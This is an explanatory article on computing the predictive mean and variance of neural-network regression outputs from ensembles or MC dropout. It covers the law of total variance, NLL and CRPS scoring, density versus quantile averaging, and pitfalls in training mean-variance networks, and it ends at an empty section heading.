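# Estimating the Mean and Variance of a Neural Network's Regression Predictions from Ensembles or Repeated Stochastic Passes

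## What a single regression network predicts, and what it leaves out

Regression means predicting a number from other information, such as the sale price of a house from its floor area, age and location. A neural network for regression is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the known answers, called targets, in a set of examples. After training, an ordinary network returns one number for each new input, with no indication of how far that number may be from the true value.

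Two numbers for each input can describe both the prediction and its uncertainty. The predictive mean is the predicted value, and the predictive variance is the estimated expected squared distance between the true target and that value. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, has the same units as the target, so a forecast can be written as "310 thousand dollars, give or take 30 thousand". One family of methods computes both numbers from many predictions for the same input, made either by several networks or by repeated, partly random runs of one network.

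### Squared error and the average target

Most regression networks minimise the mean squared error, the average over the training examples of the squared difference between output and target. For a given input, the output that minimises this error is the mean of the targets paired with that input. Suppose three houses with identical descriptions sold for 280, 300 and 350 thousand dollars. The network receives the same input for all three, so it can return only one price. An output of 300 gives squared errors of 400, 0 and 2,500, which average 967. The mean price, 310, gives 900, 100 and 1,600, which average 867, the lowest possible average.

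The general proof takes two lines, and Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, sets it out. For a fixed input x, the expected squared error of an output ŷ is E[Y² | x] − 2ŷ E[Y | x] + ŷ². Its derivative with respect to ŷ is zero only where ŷ equals E[Y | x], the average target for that input. Writing m(x) for this average, one can also split the error into two parts:

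$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-\hat y)^2 \mid x\right] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x) + \left(\hat y - m(x)\right)^2$$

In the example, 967 is the sum of 867 and (310 − 300)², which is 100. Training can reduce only the 100, because the 867 does not depend on the network. Training therefore leads to the same output, 310, for a house type that sells for 309, 310 or 311 and for one that sells for 210, 310 or 410.

Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, derived this split for a very flexible network with unlimited data. With finite data, the network's output only approximates m(x). Bishop also pointed out that the average of several correct answers need not be correct. For example, a robot arm may be able to reach a point with either of two joint settings, but the setting halfway between them may miss it.

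### Three kinds of single network

The simplest regression network predicts only a mean. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) notes that training such a network with squared error does not capture predictive uncertainty.

A simple remedy is to attach the same variance to every prediction. The modeller keeps some examples out of training, runs the trained network on them and averages the squared errors. If prices are in thousands of dollars and the average over 400 held-out houses is 900, every prediction gets a standard deviation of 30 thousand dollars, whether for a studio flat or a mansion. The examples must be held out because a flexible network can fit its training targets almost exactly, including their noise, which makes its errors on them much smaller than its errors on new examples.

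A mean-variance network has a second output, a variance that depends on the input. Nix and Weigend introduced this design in 1994 in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*. The training examples don't include correct variances, so the network is trained with a score that rewards variances that match the squared errors of its predictions. It can now predict a standard deviation of 10 for the studio flat and 200 for the mansion.

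### Noise and ignorance

The two parts of the squared error correspond to two reasons a prediction misses. The first is noise. For example, two identical flats in one building can sell for different prices because one seller was in a hurry. The noise variance, Var(Y | x), measures the size of this noise at a given input. More sales data would help estimate it more accurately but would not reduce it. The second reason is ignorance of the right function, m(x). A network trained only on city flats will still predict a price for a lighthouse, and training it on a few lighthouse sales would improve that prediction a lot. Much of the literature calls noise "aleatoric" and ignorance "epistemic" uncertainty.

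Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability may count as either, depending on the chosen inputs and the class of model. For example, if a model of house prices is also given the condition of the kitchen, it can predict some of the variation that was previously noise.

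*Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) gives the usual view that a single network with fixed weights captures only noise. Nix and Weigend's own data suggest that its variance output can also include some of the error from a poor fit. They predicted the intensity of a laser whose readings had a known rounding error of at most 0.5, but the network gave standard deviations as high as 6.92. The excess reflected places where the network fitted the data badly. On about 24,000 new points, 88.0% of the errors were smaller than two predicted standard deviations, against 95.4% for an exact Gaussian (the bell-shaped normal distribution). The variance output can account for a poor fit only where there are examples on which to measure errors, and for the lighthouse, no training example ties it to any particular value.

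We can detect our ignorance by comparing more than one plausible function. Two functions might fit every recorded sale equally well, yet one might price the lighthouse at $400,000 and the other at $900,000. Someone with only the first function would see a price of $400,000 and no sign that it was uncertain. The $500,000 gap between the two predictions is evidence that the recorded sales don't determine the price.

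Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, concluded that there seems to be no training score that makes a single network faithfully output its own epistemic uncertainty, in regression or classification. This is difficult because data contain targets but no correct value for the uncertainty about m(x). *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) reports that, in practice, networks trained without an extra penalty gave almost no epistemic uncertainty. With a penalty, the amount followed the penalty's strength, which the modeller chooses.

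Other methods get a warning signal from a single network by measuring how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation. Several of these methods need little computation, and Gillis and Trappenberg rate them highly for spotting unfamiliar inputs. But they output a distance or a density, not a variance on the target's scale.

### Two sources of several functions

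An ensemble is a set of M networks, called its members. In a deep ensemble, all members have the same architecture and training data but start from different random weights. They end training with different weights that fit the examples about equally well. The members tend to give similar outputs where training examples are dense, but the data does little to constrain their outputs elsewhere. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives five as the typical number of members. An ensemble requires training M networks and evaluating all of them for every prediction.

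The alternative requires training only once. Dropout sets a random selection of a network's units to zero at each training step, so that the network does not rely on any particular unit. It is normally switched off after training. MC dropout ("MC" for Monte Carlo, the general name for calculation by random sampling) leaves it on, so T runs on the same input, each with a different random selection, give T different outputs. Each run is called a stochastic pass and in effect evaluates a different function, though the functions all share one set of weights.

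### Scores for a mean and a standard deviation

Take a house with a predictive mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 20, in thousands of dollars, which then sells for 330. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) treats the prediction as a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² and measures how improbable the actual target y was under it:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

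The first term grows with the standard deviation, so it penalises vague predictions. The second penalises errors that are large relative to the stated standard deviation. For this house the terms are 3.91 and 1.13, which total 5.04. If the stated standard deviation had been 5, the total would have been 20.53.

A lower NLL is better, and on average over many cases the true distribution gets the lowest value. If σ is the same constant for every input, the network's output affects only the squared error in the second term, so minimising the NLL is the same as minimising the squared error. The NLL can be negative, and it depends on the units. Each NLL here would be 6.91 higher if the target were measured in dollars instead of thousands of dollars. Some texts, including Valdenegro-Toro's, drop the constant term and the factor of one half, which makes it risky to compare values across papers.

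The root mean squared error (RMSE) measures only the accuracy of the predictive mean. Errors of 10, −20 and 30 give an RMSE of 21.6, whatever the predicted standard deviations are.

Coverage is the share of true targets that fall inside the predicted intervals. For example, a network might give a 95% interval for the price of each of 100 houses, which under a Gaussian is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. If 81 of the sale prices fall inside their intervals, coverage is 81%. With Gaussian errors, the standard deviations would have to be about 1.5 times as large to reach 95%.

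A standard deviation is calibrated when its intervals contain the stated fraction of errors. For Gaussian errors, that is about 68% within one standard deviation and about 95% within two. Coverage is an average, so it can look nearly right overall while being wrong for particular groups. Suppose that errors have a standard deviation of 10 for half the houses and 30 for the other half. Using the correct overall standard deviation of 22.4 for every house gives 95% intervals with an overall coverage of 92.8%, but the coverage is almost 100% for the first half and 86% for the second.

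CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score, compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome. Let F(z) be the predicted probability that the target is at most z. The score is the area under the squared difference between F(z) and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual target:

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\right)^2 dz$$

For the house, the CRPS is 19.9 thousand dollars. If a prediction has no standard deviation, its CRPS equals its absolute error, here 30 thousand dollars. For a large miss, CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the error and the NLL grows roughly with the square of the error, so a few overconfident predictions can dominate an average NLL. The table gives both scores for the same miss of 30 thousand dollars.

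| Stated standard deviation | NLL | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.53 | 27.2 |
| 20 | 5.04 | 19.9 |
| 30 | 4.82 | 18.1 |
| 100 | 5.57 | 26.9 |

### Constant against input-dependent variance

Nix and Weigend compared constant and predicted variance on artificial data, for which they knew the true function and noise variance. The noise variance ranged from 0.02 to 1.02 across inputs. They trained on 1,000 points and evaluated on 100,000. With one constant variance, the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) was 0.882. Adding a variance output while leaving the mean unchanged lowered it to 0.566, and training both outputs together lowered it to 0.462, close to the 0.441 obtained with the true function and noise variance. The final network was also calibrated, with 67.0% of errors within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two.

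On real data, the gain from predicting a variable variance depends on the target. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, predicted properties of small molecules from the QM9 benchmark. For the energy of the highest occupied electron orbital, a plain mean-variance network improved the NLL from −1.69 with a constant variance to −1.94, and the average absolute error fell from 26.6 to 25.4. For the polarisability, which measures how easily an electric field distorts the molecule's electron cloud, the NLL improved far more, from −0.41 to −1.36. For the internal energy at absolute zero, the NLL improved only from −2.85 to −2.93, and the average absolute error rose from 5.64 to 5.89. *Halo* (2026) presents evidence that a variable variance also helps the point forecast, but the internal energy result shows that it does not always do so.

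None of these comparisons tests ignorance, because the test inputs resembled the training inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression* (Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) did test it, using ensembles of five mean-variance networks and 100,000 training points. On data with constant noise and no gaps, the ensemble's NLL was −0.88, against −0.90 for the true distribution. Another data set, with a different curve and less noise, had inputs from 0 to 1, but only the test set included inputs between 0.35 and 0.65. There the ensemble's NLL was 36.4, against −1.59 for the true distribution, evidently because the five networks' predictions differed from each other by less than their errors.

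### Who uses the two numbers

Some users want to know which experiment to run next. In active learning, a program picks the inputs whose targets are worth measuring, and *CAAL* (2026) does this with ensembles for atmospheric data. Separating noise from ignorance helps here because a new measurement can improve the function where ignorance is large, but teaches little where only noise is large. In selective prediction, a system declines to answer when the standard deviation exceeds a limit and passes the case to a person. In robotics, as Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues describe, a reliable uncertainty estimate lets the rest of the system judge whether an action is safe, so that a robot unsure of a distance can slow down.

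Physicists need the standard deviation as an error bar. *Determination of the HERA coherent diffractive J/ψ production cross section* (2025) estimates how often collisions at HERA, a former electron–proton collider in Hamburg, produced a J/ψ particle. Because a single network's result depends on its random starting weights, the study trained 100 mean-variance networks and combined their means and variances into one value with one error bar.

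## Combining many outputs into one mean and one standard deviation

Suppose five mean-variance networks, which differ only in their random starting weights, receive the same input, and the user wants one mean and one standard deviation.

| Member | Mean | Noise standard deviation | Noise variance | Squared distance of the mean from 10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
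| 3 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 10.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Average | 10.1 | 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.06 |

The predictive mean is the average of the five means, 10.1. The average noise variance, 0.254, underestimates the predictive variance because it leaves out the spread among the five means.

### The law of total variance

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treat the ensemble as a mixture with equal weights. Drawing a target Y from this mixture means picking one of the M members at random, each with probability 1/M, and then sampling Y from the Gaussian with that member's mean μₘ and noise variance σₘ². The mean of Y is the average of the members' means, μ\*.

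To find the variance, split the distance between a draw and μ\* into two parts:

$$Y - \mu_* = (Y - \mu_m) + (\mu_m - \mu_*)$$

For a given member, the first part averages zero and the second part is a fixed number. The expected square is therefore σₘ² + (μₘ − μ\*)², with no cross term. Averaging over the members gives the predictive variance:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2$$

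The first term is the average noise variance and the second is the spread. This is a case of the law of total variance, which holds for any draw in two steps. If J is the result of the first step, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid J)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid J])$$

In the example, the predictive variance is 0.254 + 0.06 = 0.314, and the standard deviation is 0.56. Noise accounts for 81% of the variance and spread for 19%. Only the variances can be added this way. The standard deviations of the two parts are 0.50 and 0.24, and their sum, 0.75, has no useful meaning.

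Gillis and Trappenberg describe the formula as exact for a mixture of Gaussians, but its derivation uses only means and variances, so it holds for members with distributions of any shape. Young, Jenkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Heteroscedastic Count Regression with Deep Double Poisson Networks*, apply it to networks that predict counts. Their work shows how a wrong noise variance makes the total variance wrong. A Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts, has a variance equal to its mean. If a Poisson network predicts 100 cars in a car park, its standard deviation must therefore be 10, even if the real counts vary by only 2. In a simulation, ensembles of Poisson networks overstated the noise, and their spread was also high despite enough training data. Adding the spread cannot correct a noise variance that is too large, because the spread is never negative.

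The same formula applies to MC dropout, with T stochastic passes in place of M members. If the members or passes output only a mean, the noise term must be estimated separately, for example as a constant from held-out data. Without the noise term, the standard deviation in the example would be 0.24 instead of 0.56.

### The form used in code

Expanding the squares gives an equivalent formula, which is the one that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues print:

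$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2\right) - \mu_*^2$$

This form of the variance formula is convenient because a program can add up the terms in one loop, without computing the mean first. In the example, it gives 102.324 − 102.01 = 0.314.

The subtraction can be very inaccurate when the means are large and close together. Adding 10,000 to each of the five means leaves the true variance at 0.314, but the formula now subtracts two numbers of about 100 million. Neural networks usually compute in 32-bit arithmetic, which can represent only multiples of 8 at that size, so the result is a multiple of 8, such as 0, 8 or −8. A negative variance has no real square root. The safe order is to compute the overall mean first, subtract it from each member's mean and then square the differences.

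Rescaling the targets to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before training also keeps the squares small. Multiplying the predictive standard deviation by the standard deviation of the original targets converts it back to the original units. For the variance, the factor is the square of the original targets' standard deviation.

If the outputs were rescaled non-linearly, such as with a logarithm, averaging before converting back gives a different answer from averaging after. If two networks predict the logarithms of 100 and 400, averaging the logarithms and then converting back gives 200, while converting first and then averaging gives 250. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (Helmersson, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), which estimates delayed effects of temperature on mortality, averages on the transformed scale and then converts the result.

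### Which number to divide by

The spread of 0.06 is the sum of the squared distances, 0.30, divided by the number of members, M. This is the variance of the mixture of these five networks alone. Training again from new random weights would produce five different networks. Dividing by M − 1 instead gives 0.075, which estimates how much predictions vary over all the networks that the same procedure could have produced.

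The smaller divisor corrects a bias. Let τ² be the variance over all possible networks. The average of M independent members has a variance of its own, τ²/M, and it moves with the members, so their distances from it are too small. On average, dividing by M gives

$$\tau^2 - \frac{\tau^2}{M} = \frac{M-1}{M}\,\tau^2$$

and dividing by M − 1 removes the shortfall. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) uses M − 1 to estimate the variance that comes from the randomness of training. Valdenegro-Toro uses M − 1 for members that output only a mean and M for the mixture of mean-variance networks. With five members, the choice changes the predictive standard deviation only from 0.56 to 0.57, and the spread of so few members is a rough estimate anyway. With two members, M − 1 doubles the spread.

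Dividing the 0.075 by M again gives 0.015. Its square root, 0.12, is the standard error of the average, which measures how far the average of five networks is likely to lie from the average of infinitely many. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) uses this variance, τ²/M, to work out how many members are needed to bring the average within a chosen distance of that limit. With 100 members, the standard error would fall to about 0.03, while the standard deviation between networks would stay near 0.27 and that of the noise near 0.50.

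| Quantity in the example | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of these five networks (divisor M) | 0.060 | 0.24 |
| Estimated variance over all possible networks (divisor M − 1) | 0.075 | 0.27 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.015 | 0.12 |
| Prediction of a new target, spread with divisor M | 0.314 | 0.56 |
| Prediction of a new target, spread with divisor M − 1 | 0.329 | 0.57 |

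Using the standard error as the error bar for a new target is a serious mistake. If the target has a standard deviation of 0.56 around 10.1, a nominal 95% interval based on the standard error of 0.12 will contain it about 33% of the time.

The average noise variance should not be divided by M again either, because having five networks estimate the noise in the same future target does not make that target less noisy. Helmersson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a different term, each member's uncertainty about its own final-layer weights. They average this term over the members and add the spread. They describe the total as a constructed measure of uncertainty, not the sampling variance of the average. In their simulations, adding the spread raised coverage in all four test settings, although some intervals still fell short of 95% coverage.

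Weather forecasters make one more correction when they compare the spread with actual errors. If the true value behaves like another member drawn from the same distribution, its expected squared distance from the ensemble mean is τ² + τ²/M, because the mean has its own sampling error. *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) gives the matching factor for a variance computed with divisor M, which is (M + 1)/(M − 1). In the example, this raises the variance from 0.06 to 0.09. Adding the noise variance gives 0.344, or a standard deviation of 0.59.

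Networks trained on the same data often violate that assumption. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026), a study of river-flow forecasts, splits each member's error into a part common to all members and a part that depends on the random start and the order of the training data. The common part cancels in any comparison between two members. If all five networks' predictions were 2 too low, the spread would still be 0.06, and no choice of divisor would reveal the error.

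### The mixture and the Gaussian that replaces it

A mixture of Gaussians is usually not a Gaussian. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues approximate the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance because that makes quantiles and probabilities easier to compute. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025), which models forces between atoms, calls this step moment matching. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) uses the same approximation. Valdenegro-Toro says that people seldom report the full mixture because it is harder to interpret.

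For the five members, the single Gaussian closely approximates the mixture. Its 95% interval runs from 9.00 to 11.20, and that interval contains 95.2% of the mixture's probability.

The mixture and the single Gaussian differ greatly when members disagree sharply. In the lighthouse example, one network predicts a price of 400 thousand dollars and another predicts 900 thousand, each with a noise standard deviation of 50 thousand. In thousands, the mean is 650 and the variance is 2,500 + 62,500 = 65,000, so the standard deviation is 255. The mixture has two separate peaks, with only 0.1% of its probability between 550 and 750, while the single Gaussian peaks at 650 and has 31% of its probability in that range. The Gaussian's 95% interval runs from 150 to 1,150, compared with 318 to 982 for the middle 95% of the mixture.

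Either distribution can have the lower (better) NLL, depending on the sale price. If the lighthouse sells for 410, the NLL is 5.54 for the mixture and 6.90 for the Gaussian; if it sells for 650, the values are 17.33 and 6.46. The mixture does better when one of the networks is nearly right. But two networks trained without any lighthouses give little reason to rule out the prices between their predictions, and a third network might well predict 650. In a small ensemble, the gaps between the mixture's peaks mostly reflect the lack of members, so the single Gaussian is often the more sensible description. Papers that report NLL should state which of the two distributions they used to compute it.

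*Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) also lists a simpler Gaussian, whose variance is only the average noise variance. For the five members, its standard deviation is 0.504, close to 0.56. For the lighthouse, it is 50, which gives a narrow forecast around a price that is very unlikely under both networks' predictions.

### Averaging densities or averaging quantiles

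The mixture averages the members' probability densities, which statisticians call the linear pool. Another method averages their quantiles. The 90% quantile of a distribution is the value that the target falls below with probability 90%. For a Gaussian member it is μₘ + 1.28σₘ, and other levels only change the factor 1.28. Averaging the members' quantiles at every level therefore gives another Gaussian, whose mean and standard deviation are the averages of the members' means and standard deviations. In the example, its mean is 10.1 and its standard deviation is 0.50.

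Quantile averaging is also called Vincentization. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) traces it to work by the biologist Vincent in 1912 and notes that simple versions have won several forecasting competitions. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) trained ten networks of each type and combined their outputs this way.

For Gaussian members, quantile averaging leaves the spread between the members' means out of the combined standard deviation. Schulz and Lerch (2022), in *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*, compare it with density averaging for two Gaussians that have means of 7 and 10 and standard deviations of 1. Both methods give a mean of 8.5, but averaging quantiles gives a single peak with a standard deviation of 1, while averaging densities gives two peaks and a standard deviation of 1.80.

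| Way of combining | Standard deviation, five members | Standard deviation, lighthouse | Shape for the lighthouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the densities (full mixture) | 0.56 | 255 | two peaks |
| Gaussian with the mixture's mean and variance | 0.56 | 255 | one peak |
| Gaussian with the average noise variance | 0.504 | 50 | one peak |
| Average the quantiles | 0.500 | 50 | one peak |

Leaving out the spread can be right if the members' variances already cover more than noise. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) derives an identity that helps to show why. For any target, the squared error of the average prediction equals the members' average squared error minus the spread (with divisor M). For a target of 10.6, the five members have an average squared error of 0.31 and a spread of 0.06, so their average prediction has a squared error of 0.25.

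Now suppose that each member's variance correctly measures its own squared error on new data, including the error in its estimate of the function. If the figures in the example are typical, the average prediction has an expected squared error of 0.254 − 0.06 = 0.194. The mixture's variance of 0.314 is then much too large, and quantile averaging gives 0.25, which is closer but still too large. The mixture's variance is more appropriate if the members' variances include only the noise in the data, or if they are too small because the networks overfitted their training data.

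Experiments support this account. In Schulz and Lerch's 2022 version, quantile averaging performed better on simulated data and wind gusts. The journal version, *Aggregating Distribution Forecasts from Deep Ensembles* (Schulz, Köhler and Lerch, 2026), extended the comparison to twelve data sets of 308 to 378,833 examples. It covered seven ways of making an ensemble, including different random starts and three forms of dropout, and three types of network output. The main score was CRPS.

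Averaging densities and averaging quantiles both generally improved on the average score of the individual members. For networks with a Gaussian output, each method won about half the time. For networks that output a histogram, quantile averaging won in about three quarters of the cases. It also won more often on larger data sets and with ensembles made from a single trained network, as in MC dropout. But averaging densities did better on the protein and wine data sets, which were not among the smallest.

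Whether averaging densities or averaging quantiles gave the better-calibrated forecast depended strongly on how confident the members were. One test trained networks on 506 records of Boston housing using bagging, which gives each network a different random resample of the data. The members with a Gaussian output were strongly overconfident. Averaging their densities produced a calibrated forecast, while averaging their quantiles corrected only a little of the overconfidence. Another test used Bayesian networks, which draw their weights at random from a learned distribution, on the 8,192 examples of the Kin8nm benchmark. These members were also overconfident, but averaging their densities made the forecast underconfident, while averaging their quantiles made it calibrated.

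Schulz and colleagues recommend averaging quantiles when the members are calibrated or underconfident, and suggest that averaging densities may be better when the members are overconfident. They also tried adding a constant to the averaged quantiles and multiplying them by a factor, both fitted on validation data. This version most often had the best score, especially on the larger data sets.

This advice applies to inputs that resemble the training data. Nearly all the study's test sets were random parts of the same data or fresh draws from the same simulation, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar inputs. For the lighthouse, averaging quantiles gives 650 with a standard deviation of 50, which removes the warning. Someone who needs that warning should keep the spread in the predictive variance, or at least report it separately, even if averaging quantiles gets a slightly better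 CRPS on ordinary cases.

### Several outputs

A network may predict several numbers at once, such as a shop's sales on Saturday and on Sunday. The predictive mean is then a list of averages, one for each output. A covariance matrix takes the place of the variance. Its diagonal holds the variance of each output, and its other entries show whether the errors of two outputs tend to go together:

$$\Sigma_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[\Sigma_m + (\mu_m-\mu_*)(\mu_m-\mu_*)^\top\right]$$

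Here μₘ is member m's list of means and Σₘ is its noise covariance matrix. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (Hoffmann and Elster, 2021) uses this formula with noise that is independent across outputs and has the same variance for each. The off-diagonal entries of the combined covariance matrix then come only from disagreement among the members' means.

Suppose the five means in the running example are predictions of Saturday's sales, in thousands of dollars, and the same members predict 20.3, 19.8, 20.4, 19.7 and 19.8 for Sunday. The Sunday average is 20.0 and the spread is 0.084. With the same average noise variance as before, Sunday's predictive variance is 0.338. Members that predict high sales for Saturday tend to do so for Sunday too, and the average product of their deviations from each day's average is 0.062. The variance of the weekend total is therefore 0.314 + 0.338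 + 2 × 0.062 = 0.776, and its standard deviation is 0.88. Treating the two days as independent would give a standard deviation of 0.81.

If the noise itself is correlated, as when rain keeps customers away on both days, the networks have to output noise covariances as well as variances.

With several outputs, the spread part of the matrix can also miss uncertainty, because the predictions of M members can differ in at most M − 1 independent directions. Five networks that each predict 1,000 numbers therefore show no spread in at least 996 directions, however uncertain the predictions are in those directions. The full matrix would have 500,500 distinct entries, so it is often practical to store only the 1,000 variances. These are enough to put an error bar on each output, but not on a sum or difference of outputs.

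Quantile averaging does not extend easily to several outputs because, as Schulz and colleagues note, statisticians have no generally agreed definition of a quantile in more than one dimension.

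## The noise variance that each network learns

The formula for the predictive variance uses each member's noise variance without correcting it. A mean-variance network learns the mean and the noise variance together, so an error in one can hide an error in the other. Five such networks may all predict a large noise variance where the data contain almost no noise.

### Two outputs and one loss

Nix and Weigend's 1994 design used two small networks, one for the mean and one for the variance, that shared only their inputs. According to *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2023), most current designs instead use one network with two outputs that share nearly all their weights.

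A variance must be positive, but the last layer of a network can produce any number, so a fixed function converts the raw output s into a variance. The two common choices are the exponential, eˢ, and the softplus, log(1 + eˢ). The softplus converts raw outputs of −3, 0 and 5 into variances of 0.05, 0.69 and 5.01, while the exponential converts them into 0.05, 1 and 148. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use the softplus and add one millionth to the result so that the loss never divides by a number too close to zero.

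The loss for one training example is the NLL without its constant:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Training follows the derivatives of this loss with respect to the two outputs:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4} = \frac{\sigma^2-(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}$$

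The derivative of the loss with respect to the variance σ² is zero when σ² equals the squared error. If several targets share one input, the best variance is their average squared error.

For the three identical houses from the first section, if the network's mean output is stuck at 300 instead of 310, the best variance rises from 867 to 967. The extra 100 comes from the error in the mean, but the network's estimate of the noise variance includes it.

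### How a poor fit becomes noise

The derivative of the loss with respect to the predicted mean is the error divided by the predicted variance, so points with a large predicted variance affect the fitted mean less. This is appropriate if the predicted variance really is noise. Suppose two thermometers measure the same temperature, one with a standard deviation of 1 degree and the other with 10. The plain average of their readings has a standard deviation of 5.0 degrees, but weighting the readings by their inverse variances reduces it to 1.0. Sluijterman and colleagues point out that, for linear models, the Gauss–Markov theorem guarantees that this weighting gives the most precise unbiased linear estimate.

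The predicted variance also grows wherever the mean fits badly. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, using a sine wave of height 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained with squared error reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates. The same network trained with the NLL still fitted a large part of the wave badly after 10 million updates, and it predicted a large noise variance there. Changing the optimiser, the architecture or other training settings did not reliably fix the problem, although larger networks and higher learning rates tended to help.

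The process starts early in training, when the network fits little more than a straight line and the predicted variance rises to match the errors. Errors above and below the line roughly cancel, so training does little to bend it. Then the network happens to fit one part of the wave, and the variance there shrinks quickly. A typical error is 0.28 in the part that is still flat and 0.01 in the fitted part, and the variances are about 0.08 and 0.0001. The gradient of the NLL with respect to the predicted mean is the error divided by the variance, so its typical size is 3.5 in the flat part and 100 in the fitted part. With squared error, the gradient would instead be 28 times as large in the flat part as in the fitted part.

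Seitzer and colleagues also express the weights as the chance of sampling each point during training. Sampling evenly from their data would give every point a chance of 1 in 1,000, but in the badly fitted region the effective chance fell to about 1 in 100,000.

Sluijterman and colleagues add a second explanation, that the loss can have several local minima. They imagine 100 targets scattered tightly around 5, 100 scattered more widely around 2, and a model with one mean for all the targets but a separate variance for each group. The loss is lower with a mean of 5 and a large variance for the second group. But a mean of 2 with a large variance for the first group is also a local minimum, and training that starts near 2 stays there.

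The points that lose influence on the fit may be the ones that matter most. Seitzer and colleagues trained networks to predict how an object moves after an agent acts on it. The networks trained with the NLL predicted high uncertainty for the cases in which something physically interesting happened, and fitted those cases poorly. Their RMSE was 0.0192, compared with 0.0068 for networks trained with squared error.

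An ensemble can't correct this if all its members neglect the same region. The predictive variance may then be about the right size, since it covers the errors, but it is wrongly divided between noise and spread. In active learning, that could lead a program to skip the inputs where more data would help.

### Variance that shrinks to zero

A network that fits its training targets almost exactly can learn too small a variance. As its squared errors approach zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to the variance approaches 1/(2σ²), which is positive and grows as the variance shrinks. Jordahn and colleagues note that training therefore drives the variance towards zero at an accelerating rate. Without a minimum variance, the training loss has no lower limit.

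The predicted variances are then far too small for new data. In Jordahn and colleagues' experiments, mean-variance networks had extremely poor NLLs until their variances were rescaled using held-out data. The networks had often ranked the inputs correctly by noise level and had only the scale wrong.

### Weighting the loss by a power of the variance

Seitzer and colleagues proposed multiplying each example's loss by a power of its own predicted variance:

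$$L_\beta = \lfloor\sigma^{2\beta}\rfloor\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial L_\beta}{\partial\mu} = \frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}}$$

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean that training treats the factor inside them as a constant when it computes derivatives. Without them, the loss for β = 1 would become ½σ² log σ² + ½(y − μ)², and the best variance would be the same for every input, regardless of the errors.

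When β is 0, the loss is the ordinary NLL, and when β is 1, its derivative with respect to the mean is the same as that of squared error. The table shows results for three values of β on the sine wave.

| β | Factor that multiplies the error | Pull in the fitted part | Pull in the flat part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/σ² | 100 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 1/σ | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with β = 0.5, and the networks they trained with it learned the sine wave without difficulty. For the moving object, the RMSE fell from 0.0192 to 0.0064. Results on standard benchmarks were mixed. On the Energy data, which describe 768 buildings, the RMSE fell from 2.25 to 1.12 and the NLL from 3.22 to 2.41. On Concrete, the RMSE fell from 6.08 to 5.61 while the NLL hardly changed, and on Yacht, with only 308 examples, the RMSE rose from 1.22 to 2.35. Plain squared error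 had the best RMSE, or statistically tied for it, on all twelve data sets, compared with seven for β = 0.5 and five for the ordinary NLL.

### Separating the two fits

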